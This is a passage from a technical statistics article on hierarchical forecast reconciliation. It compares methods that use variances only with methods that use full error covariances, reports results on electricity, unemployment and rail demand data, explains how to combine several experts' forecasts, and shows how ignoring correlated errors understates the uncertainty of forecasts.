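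With stores below the regions, this is no longer true. All three indirect forecasts of AA subtract the forecast for AB, and two of them start from Total. If the forecast for AB is too high, all three tend to be too low. Their errors are correlated even if all seven base forecasts have independent errors.

Suppose the seven base errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, as OLS assumes. The table compares the weights that reconciliation gives the four forecasts of AA with inverse-variance weights for the same forecasts.

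| Forecast of AA | Error variance | Inverse-variance weight | Weight in reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 48% | 61.9% |
| A − AB | 2 | 24% | 23.8% |
| Total − AB − BA − BB | 4 | 12% | 4.8% |
| Total − B − AB | 3 | 16% | 9.5% |

The reconciled forecast has an error variance of 0.619. Inverse-variance weights would give 0.691, 12% higher, because they count errors shared by the indirect forecasts more than once. The last two forecasts in the table have a correlation of 0.58, and reconciliation cuts their combined weight from 28% to 14%.

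A forecaster who reconciles with a diagonal matrix ignores covariances less completely than one who uses inverse-variance weights in an ordinary combination. The diagonal matrix leaves out the covariances between base forecast errors, which would have to be estimated. The formula still accounts for the correlations that arise from adding and subtracting the same base forecasts, and S and the variances determine these exactly.

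### What estimating the covariances costs

MinT can also be written as a regression. The indirect forecast of region A minus the direct one is 52 − 45 = 7, which is the gap. Granger and Ramanathan's regression for two forecasts therefore becomes a regression of A's past errors on past gaps, whose coefficient is the weight on the indirect forecast. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller, 2026) describes the general form, which Møller and others derived in 2024. This form regresses the errors of each bottom-level base forecast on the gaps for all the series above the bottom level.

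The earlier formula for estimation error, (m − 1)/(T − m), then applies to each bottom-level series, where m is the number of direct and indirect forecasts and T is the number of past errors. If the errors are normal and independent over time, estimating the full covariance matrix from 40 past errors raises the expected MSE of store AA's forecast by 3/36, or about 8%, above what the true matrix would give. With 15 series above the bottom level instead of three, the increase is 15/24, or about 63%. The increase depends on the number of series above the bottom level, since each one adds a gap and a coefficient to estimate, so adding stores to existing regions does not raise it.

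Møller and others showed that shrinking W towards its diagonal is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the squared distance of the coefficients from chosen values. Here those values are the coefficients from variances-only reconciliation, 1/7 for A and 2/7 for B. Using full covariances gives 0 and 1/3. Halving the covariances gives 0.1 and 0.3, which is 70% of the way from the full-covariance values to the variances-only values.

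## Does using covariances improve reconciled forecasts?

Wickramasuriya and colleagues made the original case for shrinkage in a 2019 paper that compared several choices of the error covariance matrix in simulations and on Australian domestic tourism data. According to Nugteren and colleagues, shrinkage estimators typically performed best. MinT(Shrink) became the usual recommendation, but later comparisons have been less consistent.

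### Two Australian data sets

Li and colleagues tested reconciliation methods on two sets of Australian series. The first covers daily electricity generation by energy source from June 2019 to June 2020 and has 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level. The second covers monthly unemployment from January 2010 to July 2023, divided by length of job search (six groups) and by state or territory (eight). It has 63 series, 48 of them at the bottom level, and these 48 must add up to both the totals by length of job search and the totals by state or territory.

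They fitted a separate Box-Jenkins model to every series and kept the last fifth of each record for testing. The forecasts ran up to seven days ahead for electricity and twelve months ahead for unemployment. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE.

| Method | Electricity, all series | Unemployment, all series | Unemployment, national total | Unemployment, bottom level |
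|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 11.58 | 24.84 | 115.57 | 8.19 |
| Bottom-up | 12.12 | 31.56 | 197.33 | 8.19 |
| OLS | 11.39 | 22.95 | 127.69 | 7.47 |
| MinT(Sample) | 11.16 | 24.14 | 139.84 | 8.00 |
| MinT(Shrink) | 11.09 | 24.74 | 148.79 | 7.34 |
| Shrinkage towards one common factor | 11.08 | 22.60 | 130.71 | 7.26 |

On the electricity data, the sample covariance matrix beat OLS by 2%, and shrinking it towards its diagonal brought a further 0.6%. On the unemployment data, OLS was the best of the three standard methods overall, and MinT(Shrink) was hardly better than no reconciliation.

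The national total largely determines the overall unemployment figures. These figures are close to the square root of the MSE averaged over all 63 series, so series with large errors dominate. Under MinT(Shrink), the national total accounts for more than half of the squared error. At the bottom level, MinT(Shrink) was the most accurate of the three standard methods. The test covers only 21 starting points with overlapping forecasts, all from the end of 2020 onwards, when unemployment was recovering from the pandemic. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the methods rank in ordinary years, but it shows how shrinkage can fail.

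### What shrinking towards zero removes

The bottom-level unemployment forecasts had an RMSE of 8.19. If the 48 errors had been unrelated, their sum would have had an RMSE of about √48 × 8.19, or 57. The bottom-up national forecast had an RMSE of 197, so its MSE was twelve times as large as it would have been with unrelated errors. An average correlation of only 0.24 between 48 equally variable errors would produce this difference. A bias that all the forecasts shared during the test period would have the same effect.

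Variances-only reconciliation ignores this common error. In a simpler hierarchy with just the national total and the 48 bottom-level series, the variances alone imply an RMSE of 57 for the bottom-up total, compared with 116 for the direct forecast, so the direct forecast would get a weight of only 19%. In fact the direct forecast was far more accurate than the bottom-up forecast, and its best weight was at least 74% unless the two forecasts' errors were negatively correlated. OLS treats all 49 base forecasts as equally accurate, which gives the direct forecast a weight of 48/49, or 98%. That assumption is wrong, but here it kept the reconciled total close to the more accurate forecast.

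MinT(Shrink) keeps part of each covariance. Halving them all would reduce the implied variance of the bottom-up total by 46%, yet 130 independent past errors are enough to estimate that variance directly with a standard error of about 12%. The usual formula for the amount of shrinkage minimises the errors in the individual matrix entries. This can justify shrinking the 1,128 covariances between bottom-level series, since each may be small and imprecise. When the covariances are added up, however, their sampling errors partly cancel, while shrinking makes every positive covariance too small and these errors accumulate.

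Shrinking towards a common-factor target avoids much of this problem. Li and colleagues estimate the factor as the average error across all series in each period and regress each series' errors on it. If one national shock causes most of the common error, shrinking towards this target reduces the noise in the covariances without removing the covariance caused by the shock. On the unemployment data, this target lowered the RMSE for the national total from 148.79 with MinT(Shrink) to 130.71, and it also did better at every other level. However, no reconciliation method was as accurate as the base forecast for the total.

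In the electricity data, by contrast, errors for different sources partly cancelled. The bottom-up total had an RMSE of 23.5, whereas uncorrelated bottom-level errors would have given about 33. This is plausible, because generators burn less coal or gas when there is more wind than expected. There was no large common error for the factor target to preserve, so it improved on MinT(Shrink) by only 0.01.

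Estimation error, which grows with the number of series above the bottom level, seems to explain much of the remaining pattern. Electricity has 8 such series and unemployment has 15, and the first test forecasts used about 293 past errors for electricity and 131 for unemployment. If these errors were independent, estimating the full matrix would raise the MSE by about 3% for electricity and 13% for unemployment. Removing those increases would lower the RMSE of MinT(Sample) from 11.16 to about 11.0 for electricity and from 24.14 to about 22.7 for unemployment. These figures are rough because the formula applies to one-step forecasts, but they suggest that MinT with the true covariances would have been more accurate than OLS on both data sets.

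Penalising the weights gave similar results. Li and colleagues combined the sample covariance matrix with an egalitarian LASSO penalty on the weights of the direct and indirect forecasts. When they computed the weights separately for each series, the overall unemployment RMSE fell from 24.14 to 22.62. Adding the same penalty to the factor version gave 22.34, the study's lowest overall RMSE for unemployment. For electricity, the best combination of a factor target and a penalty gave 11.06.

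Li and colleagues also tested the level conditional coherent method of Hollyman and colleagues, which assumes uncorrelated bottom-level errors. Its overall RMSE was 11.66 for electricity and 28.57 for unemployment, both worse than the base forecasts. But this method differs from MinT in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of ignoring covariances.

### Variances alone against the full matrix

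Li and colleagues did not test variances-only reconciliation, so the difference between OLS and MinT(Sample) in their table combines the effects of adding variances and adding covariances. Nguyen, Fazlagic and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions*, tested all four methods on passenger numbers from 12 stations in the Copenhagen S-train network.

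The bottom level of Nguyen and colleagues' hierarchy contains the 132 flows from one station to another. These add up to 24 station totals, one for departures and one for arrivals at each station. One neural network predicted the station totals and another predicted the flows, both for the next 20 minutes. They estimated the covariances from roughly 10,000 intervals in 2017 and tested the forecasts on another 2,852.

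| Method | MSE, station totals | MSE, flows between stations | MSE, all 156 series | Reduction from base forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 9.364 | 0.782 | 2.103 | — |
| OLS | 9.325 | 0.780 | 2.094 | 0.4% |
| Variances only | 9.274 | 0.777 | 2.085 | 0.9% |
| MinT(Shrink) | 9.161 | 0.768 | 2.060 | 2.0% |
| MinT(Sample) | 9.111 | 0.765 | 2.049 | 2.6% |

Reconciling with variances alone produced about a third of the total improvement, and adding the covariances produced the rest. Shrinkage reduced the gain somewhat because there was little estimation error to remove. With 24 series above the bottom level and 10,000 independent past errors, estimating the full matrix should raise the MSE by only about 0.24%.

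On these figures, ignoring the true covariances makes the reconciled forecasts about 2% less accurate. Reconciliation with the sample covariance matrix would have needed roughly 1,200 past intervals, or 22 weekdays, to beat reconciliation with variances only. It would have needed more if errors only 20 minutes apart are correlated, as they may be.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network to map the base forecasts directly to reconciled ones, without estimating a covariance matrix. It did about as well as MinT, with an MSE over all series of 2.057, between those of MinT(Shrink) and MinT(Sample). It reduced errors more than MinT(Sample) did when trains were late or cancelled, possibly because covariances estimated over the whole training period do not describe errors during disruptions well.

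The covariances mattered far less than the quality of the forecasts. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the neural reconciler the actual station totals instead of the forecast totals, the MSE of the flow forecasts fell by 34% from its base level. Nobody has the actual totals in advance, but the experiment shows how much the error could fall with more accurate station forecasts.

Variances-only reconciliation has done better on other data sets. In a later paper, *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* (2024), Hollyman and colleagues write that OLS and variances-only reconciliation often match or beat MinT(Shrink) for single-value forecasts. But in their own experiments, MinT(Shrink) generally improved accuracy.

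### One series at several frequencies

A company may forecast the same sales by month, quarter and year. These forecasts form a temporal hierarchy, because the monthly forecasts should add up to the quarterly ones, and the quarterly ones to the yearly one. The covariances are now between errors for different periods of one series, so ignoring them means ignoring autocorrelation, the tendency of errors in one period to resemble those in the next.

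Such correlation arises even when the forecasts are as good as possible. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* derives it for series that depend on their own past values. Suppose each month's value equals 0.8 times the previous month's value plus a new shock with a variance of 1, and a forecaster predicts the next three months at once. The first month's error is the first shock. The second month's error is the second shock plus 0.8 times the first, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.62.

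For the whole quarter, the three monthly errors add up to

2.44 × first shock + 1.8 × second shock + third shock

This sum has a variance of 10.19, while the three monthly variances (1, 1.64 and 2.05) add up to only 4.69. A diagonal covariance matrix therefore understates the error variance of the quarterly sum by more than half.

The damage to the reconciled forecast may still be small. Suppose the error in the direct quarterly forecast consists of the same shocks plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1.81, for a total variance of 12. The monthly forecasts are the best possible, so MinT with the true matrix leaves them unchanged. Variances-only reconciliation gives the direct quarterly forecast a weight of 28%, which raises the quarterly MSE from 10.19 to 10.34, or 1.4%. The direct forecast and the sum of the monthly forecasts share most of their error, so they are usually close and the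 wrong weight matters little.

Records are also short for temporal hierarchies. A hierarchy of quarters, half-years and years has seven forecasts for each year and 28 variances and covariances, but ten years of data supply only ten complete sets of errors. With three forecasts above the bottom level, estimating the full matrix from ten independent sets would raise the expected MSE by 50%. Unsurprisingly, forecasters generally assume a diagonal matrix for temporal hierarchies, as *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) observes. One common version uses a single variance for all periods at the same level, so ten years provide 40 errors for estimating the quarterly variance.

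*Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) describes autocovariance scaling, a compromise by Nystrup and others that estimates the covariances between periods at the same level and ignores those between levels. In the quarterly example, this means estimating 14 variances and covariances instead of 28. Girolimetto and colleagues list versions that need even fewer estimates because they assume that each error depends on the one before it in a fixed proportion.

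The choice of estimator hardly mattered in at least one set of experiments. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) simulated temporal hierarchies with Box-Jenkins base forecasts and tried various shrinkage and scaling estimators, which gave results very similar to those of the estimators it reports in detail.

Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues studied a case with much more data, three years of hourly heating demand in three areas of Aarhus, Denmark. They reconciled forecasts for the next 24 hours with forecasts for blocks of 6, 12 and 24 hours. Their regression on the gaps between levels gives recent observations more weight. When they updated the estimates every hour, reconciliation reduced the RMSE in every area and at every level and horizon.

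Hourly updating uses the same observations repeatedly, which violates the usual assumption of independent errors, so they also tried updating once a day, but the forecasts were generally less accurate. With daily updating, shrinking the estimates more towards bottom-up forecasting helped the forecasts for the next few hours and hurt those for later in the day, so the best amount of shrinkage can depend on the horizon. They did not compare their method with variances-only reconciliation, so the study shows that reconciliation helped but not how much the covariances contributed.

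Cross-temporal reconciliation makes forecasts add up across both series and frequencies. If Li and colleagues' 63 unemployment series were forecast monthly, every two, three, four and six months, and yearly, each series would have 28 forecasts a year. The full covariance matrix would have 1,764 rows and would have to be estimated from only 13 complete years. Forecasters must therefore simplify it heavily, for example by ignoring covariances between periods or between series. Nugteren and colleagues report that the best estimator in one comparison by Di Fonzo and Girolimetto was a form of shrinkage based on one-step errors. *Improving the forecast accuracy of wind power by leveraging multiple hierarchical structure* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that cross-temporal reconciliation may not be much more accurate than temporal reconciliation alone.

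### Why the covariances are hard to estimate

Large hierarchies often have more series than past errors for each one. For example, a hierarchy with 100 series and two years of monthly data has only 24 errors per series from which to estimate the 5,050 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. The sample covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the usual MinT formula fails. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) proposes an iterative method for very short records.

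The sample version of MinT can sometimes be computed even when the sample covariance matrix of all the errors has no inverse. An equivalent formula, which Girolimetto and colleagues use in their software, inverts only the covariance matrix of the gaps, which has one row for each series above the bottom level. A retailer with 1,000 stores, ten regions and a national total has 1,011 series but only 11 gaps, so sixty months of errors are enough. Estimating the covariances would still raise the MSE by about 23%.

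Forecasters usually estimate the error covariance matrix from in-sample residuals, the differences between the data and a model fitted to those same data. These residuals are smaller than real forecast errors, especially for models with many coefficients. Suppose two series each have random noise with a variance of 1, and a forecaster fits a regression to 60 observations of each, using 2 coefficients for the first and 12 for the second. The average squared residuals are about 0.97 and 0.80, while the error variances for new observations are about 1.03 and 1.20. The residuals make the second model look more accurate when it is less accurate, so even reconciliation that uses only variances would adjust the first forecast more when it should adjust the second more.

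Holding back some data gives more realistic errors, but fewer of them. *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies* (2024) estimates the covariance matrix both from in-sample errors and from a separate validation period of 92 days. For a hierarchy with eight series above the bottom level, like the electricity data, estimating the full matrix would increase MSE by about 10% with 92 errors, compared with 3% with 293.

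Variances and covariances of forecast errors often grow at different rates as the horizon lengthens. Li and colleagues reused the one-step matrix for forecasts up to twelve months ahead, so it may not suit the longer horizons.

Suppose monthly sales in one region follow a random walk, in which every shock is permanent, and sales in another vary around a fixed level. Both forecasts have a one-step error variance of 1. Twelve months ahead, the error variance is 12 for the first region and still 1 for the second. The one-step matrix assigns the two forecasts equal variances, although most of any correction at twelve months should go to the first region's forecast.

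The alternative is to estimate a separate matrix for each horizon from multi-step errors. Nguyen and colleagues used their long record to do this for six 20-minute steps. Their neural reconciler, trained on all six horizons together, still had a lower MSE than MinT(Sample) at every horizon. With monthly data, multi-step errors overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent errors.

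### Newer estimators

Double shrinkage pulls the sample covariance matrix towards two targets. A forecaster could use a diagonal matrix and one with common correlations, and estimate the weight on each from the data. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) reports that existing versions bring only limited improvements over ordinary shrinkage or need a lot of computation. The forecaster also has to estimate a second shrinkage intensity from the same past errors.

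*Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) argues that researchers have been shrinking a larger matrix than necessary. MinT amounts to regressing errors on the gaps. Only the matrix of the gaps' sums of squares and cross-products can make that regression unstable, so only that matrix needs shrinking. For the unemployment data, it has 15 rows and 120 distinct entries, compared with 63 rows and 2,016 distinct entries for the full covariance matrix.

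Møller and others have reduced the number of estimates needed in temporal hierarchies. In one approach, they describe the covariance matrix with a few parameters. In another, they test the regression coefficients and drop those that are not statistically significant, so each forecast is adjusted only for gaps that have helped to predict its errors.

### When variances are enough

Girolimetto and colleagues describe variances-only reconciliation as typically fast and stable. It suits hierarchies with many series above the bottom level and few past errors. If ignoring the covariances makes forecasts 2% worse, as it did on the railway data, a hierarchy with three series above the bottom level needs about 150 independent past errors before the sample covariance matrix does better than variances alone. A hierarchy with 11 such series needs about 560, which is more than 46 years of monthly data.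 Shrinkage can do better than variances alone with fewer past errors, provided that its target does not remove an important common error.

A forecaster can check for such an error without estimating the whole matrix, by comparing the past accuracy of the direct and bottom-up forecasts of the total. In the monthly example, the variances correctly imply that the bottom-up forecast is better, and ignoring the covariances makes the forecasts only 1.4% less accurate. In the unemployment data, the variances imply that the bottom-up forecast has half the RMSE of the direct one, but its RMSE was actually 70% higher. Using variances alone is a poor choice for a hierarchy like that, and OLS or a common-factor target is safer.

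## What if each series in the hierarchy has several forecasts?

A retailer's statistical model, its sales staff and an outside consultant may each forecast sales for the company and its regions. The retailer then has to combine the forecasts of each series so that the combined regional forecasts add up to the combined company forecast. Combining forecasts one series at a time doesn't generally produce coherent forecasts, and MinT takes only one forecast per series.

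Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, solve both problems in one step. They call every source of forecasts an expert, whether a model, a forecasting service or a person.

### The one-step formula

Suppose two experts each forecast Total, A and B. Stack the six forecasts in a column ŷ, with expert 1's three forecasts first, and let W be the error covariance matrix of all six. Let y be the column of the three unknown outcomes and K a matrix that repeats them once for each expert. Here K consists of two identity matrices, one above the other. The method looks for the y that minimises

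(ŷ − Ky)′ W⁻¹ (ŷ − Ky)

subject to Total − A − B = 0. It therefore finds the coherent figures closest to all six forecasts, with W⁻¹ playing the same role as in MinT. In terms of the summing matrix S, the solution is

**ỹ = S (S′K′W⁻¹KS)⁻¹ S′K′W⁻¹ ŷ**

This is the MinT formula with KS in place of S, except for the leading S. With one expert, K is the identity matrix and the formula is MinT. With one series, S is the number 1 and K is a column of ones, so the formula gives the full-covariance weights. If an expert forecasts only some of the series, K has no rows for the missing forecasts.

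Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that, if the forecasts are unbiased and W is known, no other linear, unbiased and coherent combination has a smaller error variance for any series.

The formula lets an expert's forecast for B affect the combined forecast for A through the covariances as well as the constraint. Other researchers have combined related series jointly without requiring them to add up. *Global combinations of expert forecasts* borrows the idea from machine learning, where methods that use the links between tasks can beat those that treat each task separately. Chen and Zhao's *Combining Forecasts from Multiple Experts for Multiple Variables* (2026) found that pooling the variables can beat combining forecasts for each one separately in some forecasting environments.

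Using all the covariances adds a lot of estimation error, though. Li and colleagues' result that MinT is a set of full-covariance combinations also holds with several experts. With two experts, region A has five independent forecasts: each expert's own forecast for A, each expert's Total minus B, and expert 1's Total minus expert 2's B. With three experts and 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level, each bottom-level series has 55. The exact formula for estimation error, (m − 1)/(T − m), then implies that estimating W from 140 independent past errors would raise the MSE by 64%.

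### Two ways to ignore covariances

A forecaster can simplify W by assuming that errors are uncorrelated across experts. This leaves one block for each expert. In the table, × marks an entry to estimate, and T1 is expert 1's forecast for Total.

| | T1 | A1 | B1 | T2 | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | × | × | × | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | × | × | × | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | × | × | × | 0 | 0 | 0 |
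| T2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × | × |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × | × |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × | × |

The forecaster can instead assume that errors are uncorrelated across series. Sorting the same six forecasts by series then gives one block per series.

| | T1 | T2 | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | × | × | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | × | × | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 0 | 0 | × | × | 0 | 0 |
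| A2 | 0 | 0 | × | × | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × |

Which pattern needs fewer estimates depends on whether there are more experts or more series. With p experts and n series, the numbers of variances and covariances are:

| Matrix | Formula | 2 experts, 3 series | 3 experts, 23 series | 20 experts, 7 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | np(np + 1)/2 | 21 | 2,415 | 9,870 |
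| One block per expert | pn(n + 1)/2 | 12 | 828 | 560 |
| One block per series | np(p + 1)/2 | 9 | 138 | 1,470 |
| Variances only | np | 6 | 69 | 140 |

Neither assumption is realistic in most hierarchies. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) notes that experts' errors depend on each other when the experts use the same information or similar methods. One block per series is the more plausible pattern because it keeps the correlations between experts' errors for the same series, which are probably high if the experts share data.

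The less plausible pattern can still give better forecasts. If sales in region A surge unexpectedly, every expert's forecasts for region A and for the company are too low by the same amount. With the true W, such a shock doesn't affect the one-step weights, just as it doesn't affect full-covariance weights or MinT.

With one block per expert, the formula amounts to reconciling each expert's forecasts by MinT and then weighting the results by the inverses of their error covariance matrices. Each reconciliation still accounts for the shock, since the block contains the covariance between the errors for Total and A. Wrongly treating different experts' errors as uncorrelated affects only the weights between experts, which become more equal, as inverse-variance weights did in Elliott's example of a shared shock. With one block per series, the weights between experts account for the shock, but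 the reconciliation treats the errors for Total and A as uncorrelated.

### Combining first or reconciling first

A forecaster can also combine and reconcile in sequence. One method is to combine the experts' forecasts for each series and then reconcile the results. Another is to reconcile each expert's forecasts so that they are coherent, and then average them across experts. The average stays coherent as long as each expert has the same weight for every series, but this second method doesn't work if some experts forecast only some of the series.

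*Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering* (2024) applied the reconcile-first approach to several alternative hierarchies, which it built by grouping similar series. It reconciled the forecasts in each hierarchy and averaged the results with equal weights. On both mortality and tourism data, the average was more accurate than the forecasts from any single hierarchy reported.

To see how the order matters, suppose expert 1 forecasts 100, 45 and 48 for Total, A and B, with error variances of 4, 1 and 2. Expert 2 forecasts 93, 48 and 52, with error variances of 1, 4 and 2. All six errors are uncorrelated.

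| Method | Total | A | B | Sum of the three error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 alone, reconciled | 96 | 46 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Expert 2 alone, reconciled | 94 | 44 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Average, then reconcile | 96.50 | 46.50 | 50 | 2.32 |
| Reconcile, then average | 95 | 45 | 50 | 2.00 |
| One step | 94.77 | 45.23 | 49.54 | 1.72 |

Expert 1's Total is 7 above the sum of the regions, and expert 2's is 7 below it. Averaging the two experts' forecasts first cancels the gaps and leaves nothing to reconcile. It also discards information, because expert 1's gap most likely came from the forecast for Total and expert 2's from the forecast for A. Reconciling each expert's forecasts first uses that information. The one-step method also gives more weight to expert 2 on Total and to expert 1 on A.

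Some conditions make the methods agree:

- If errors are uncorrelated across series, as in this example, the one-step method is the same as computing full-covariance weights for each series and then reconciling with the variances of the combined forecasts.
- If errors are uncorrelated across experts and every expert has the same error covariance matrix, the one-step method is the same as simple averaging with MinT, in either order. Adding a shock that all the experts share doesn't change this.
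- If the forecaster reconciles every expert's forecasts with the same matrix, as OLS does, and gives each expert the same weight for every series, the order of the two steps makes no difference.

### Simulated experts

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo simulated a company with two regions and four stores. Two factors and an unforeseeable shock drive each store's sales. Each expert's forecasts capture part of the two factors and contain noise that is independent across experts. The researchers estimated the covariances from 50, 100 or 200 past errors, shrinking each block or the full matrix towards its diagonal, and repeated every design 500 times.

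The table compares two designs with 200 past errors and noise correlated across series. In one, every expert captures half of each factor. In the other, each expert captures randomly chosen shares, so some capture much more than others. The figures are MSEs relative to the simple average without reconciliation.

| Method | Equal skill, 4 experts | Equal skill, 20 experts | Unequal skill, 4 experts | Unequal skill, 20 experts |
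|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then reconcile | 0.928 | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.988 |
| Reconcile, then average | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| Non-negative covariance-based weights, then reconcile | 0.935 | 1.019 | 0.864 | 0.832 |
| One step, variances only | 0.927 | 0.983 | 0.903 | 0.949 |
| One step, one block per series | 0.935 | 1.040 | 0.873 | 0.818 |
| One step, one block per expert | 0.868 | 0.968 | 0.826 | 0.903 |
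| One step, full matrix | 0.906 | 1.451 | 0.762 | 0.993 |

When the experts were equally skilled, a covariance matrix with one block per expert did best, and the covariances between experts were not worth estimating. With 20 experts, using the full matrix, even with shrinkage, was 45% worse than taking the simple average.

When the experts differed in skill, the covariances between them helped to identify the more skilled ones. With four experts, the full covariance matrix gave the most accurate forecasts. With 20, it had too many entries to estimate, and one block per series did best. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo recommend one block per expert as the default and write that it was best or tied for best in every simulation setting, but these results contradict that claim.

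In three of their six designs, all the experts are equally skilled, which favours methods that weight them about equally. When the noise was also uncorrelated across series, the choice of method hardly mattered. With four experts who each captured half of the factors and 100 past errors, the relative MSE was 0.950 for averaging first, 0.942 for reconciling first and 0.945 for one block per expert. Using only the variances was slightly better, at 0.938.

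They also simulated experts who joined and left the panel, as survey forecasters do. Averaging and then reconciling was hard to beat when there were many such experts. With 20 equally skilled experts and 100 past errors, this method had a relative MSE of 0.938, against 0.937 for one block per expert. With 50 past errors, it had the lower MSE, 0.944 against 0.966. Replacing the simple average with inverse-MSE weights before reconciling roughly doubled the MSE in both cases, perhaps because an expert with very few past errors can look extremely accurate by luck.

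### Three models of electricity generation

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also used the 23 Australian electricity series from the previous section. They forecast every series up to seven days ahead with a Box-Jenkins model, a version of exponential smoothing called TBATS, and a method that separates trend and season. The first forecasts used 140 days of data, and each later set used one more day. The table again gives MSEs relative to the simple average.

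| Method | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | All seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (TBATS), reconciled | 1.048 | 1.012 | 1.026 |
| Average, then reconcile | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Reconcile, then average | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Inverse-MSE weights, then reconcile | 0.959 | 1.011 | 0.991 |
| Non-negative covariance-based weights, then reconcile | 1.003 | 1.098 | 1.077 |
| One step, variances only | 0.975 | 1.005 | 0.996 |
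| One step, one block per series | 1.017 | 1.098 | 1.083 |
| One step, one block per expert | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| One step, full matrix | 0.991 | 1.109 | 1.071 |

Using one block per expert gave the lowest MSE overall. For the next day, it was 4% better than averaging then reconciling, but over the whole week it was less than 1% better. From the fifth day onwards, both equal-weight methods had lower MSEs. In average absolute error, using one block per expert stayed ahead on all seven days, though only slightly on the last.

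The advantage may shrink at longer horizons because the method uses the covariances of one-day-ahead errors for every horizon. Equal weights don't depend on the horizon, so this can affect only the reconciliation step.

Estimating covariances between the models made the forecasts worse. Using one block per series requires only 138 estimates, compared with 828 for one block per expert, but its overall MSE was 8% higher than the simple average's. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since estimating weights for three forecasts from 140 independent errors should raise the MSE by only about 1.5%. One possible cause is that Girolimetto and Di Fonzo estimated the covariances from in-sample residuals. The weights may also have suited one-day forecasts better than later ones, since the gap with the simple average grew from 2% on the first day to 10% on the seventh.

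They then tested which methods could be ruled out as the most accurate for each series. For the next day, at their strictest setting, the method with one block per expert remained a candidate for 22 of the 23 series, reconciling and then averaging for 19, and averaging and then reconciling for 17. Over all seven days, each of the three remained a candidate for 21 series.

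## Does ignoring covariances distort the stated uncertainty?

A central bank that forecasts inflation of 2.4% may also publish a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. When it combines forecasts, it needs the error covariances both to choose the weights and to estimate how far the combined forecast is likely to miss. Ignoring the covariances can be harmless when choosing the weights but seriously distort the estimate of the likely miss.

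Suppose four unbiased forecasts have normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Equal weights are optimal, as they would be if the errors were independent, so a forecaster who ignores the correlations still picks the best weights. The error variance of the average is the sum of all 16 entries of the covariance matrix divided by 16:

(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.9) / 16 = 0.925

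If the errors are assumed to be independent, the 12 covariances are zero and the variance of the average's error is 0.25. The forecaster would then publish a 95% interval of ±0.98 around the average, which would contain only about 69% of outcomes. The correct interval is ±1.89.

The same thing happens when the weights are slightly wrong. For two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.21 and a correlation of 0.8, inverse-variance weights raise the MSE only 1.6% above the optimum. But the combination's true error variance is 0.98, and a forecaster who assumes independence would state 0.55. This error in the stated variance is proportional to the covariance, so it remains even when the two variances are equal and the loss from poor weights disappears.

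### More forecasts make it worse

For k forecasts with equal error variances s² and the same correlation r between every pair,

**variance of the average = s² [1 + (k − 1) r] / k = r s² + (1 − r) s² / k**

Adding forecasts shrinks only the second term, so the variance falls towards r s², the part that all the errors share. Assuming independence gives a variance of s²/k, which falls towards zero, so the resulting intervals become less reliable as the number of forecasts grows. The table shows how often a supposed 95% interval contains the outcome.

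| Forecasts averaged | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 48% |
| 40 | 42% | 31% | 26% |

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated the forecast error variance s² and the correlation r between forecasters' errors for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. At the shortest horizon, the correlation was 0.80 for output growth and 0.58 for inflation. Their estimates imply that the average of 15 growth forecasts has a root MSE of about 3.9 percentage points at an annual rate. Assuming independent errors would give 1.1 points, and a 95% interval based on that figure would cover about 42% of outcomes if the errors were normal.

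Diebold and colleagues prove that the equal-correlation formula gives the average MSE over all groups of k forecasters for any covariance matrix, provided that s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s². The formula therefore fitted the survey almost perfectly, but this does not show that the forecasters were equally correlated. To state the uncertainty of a simple average, a forecaster needs only the average variance and the average covariance. A panel of 40 has 780 covariances, but errors in estimating them partly cancel in their average.

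Disagreement among the forecasters is an even worse guide to the uncertainty of their average than the assumption of independent errors. In the example with four forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance of the forecasts around their own average is only 0.1, because the shared error moves them all together. Dividing that variance by four, as if the forecasts were independent, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.16, but the average's error actually has a standard deviation of 0.96. An interval extending 1.96 of these standard errors on either side of the average would cover roughly a quarter of outcomes.

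### How many independent forecasts is a panel worth?

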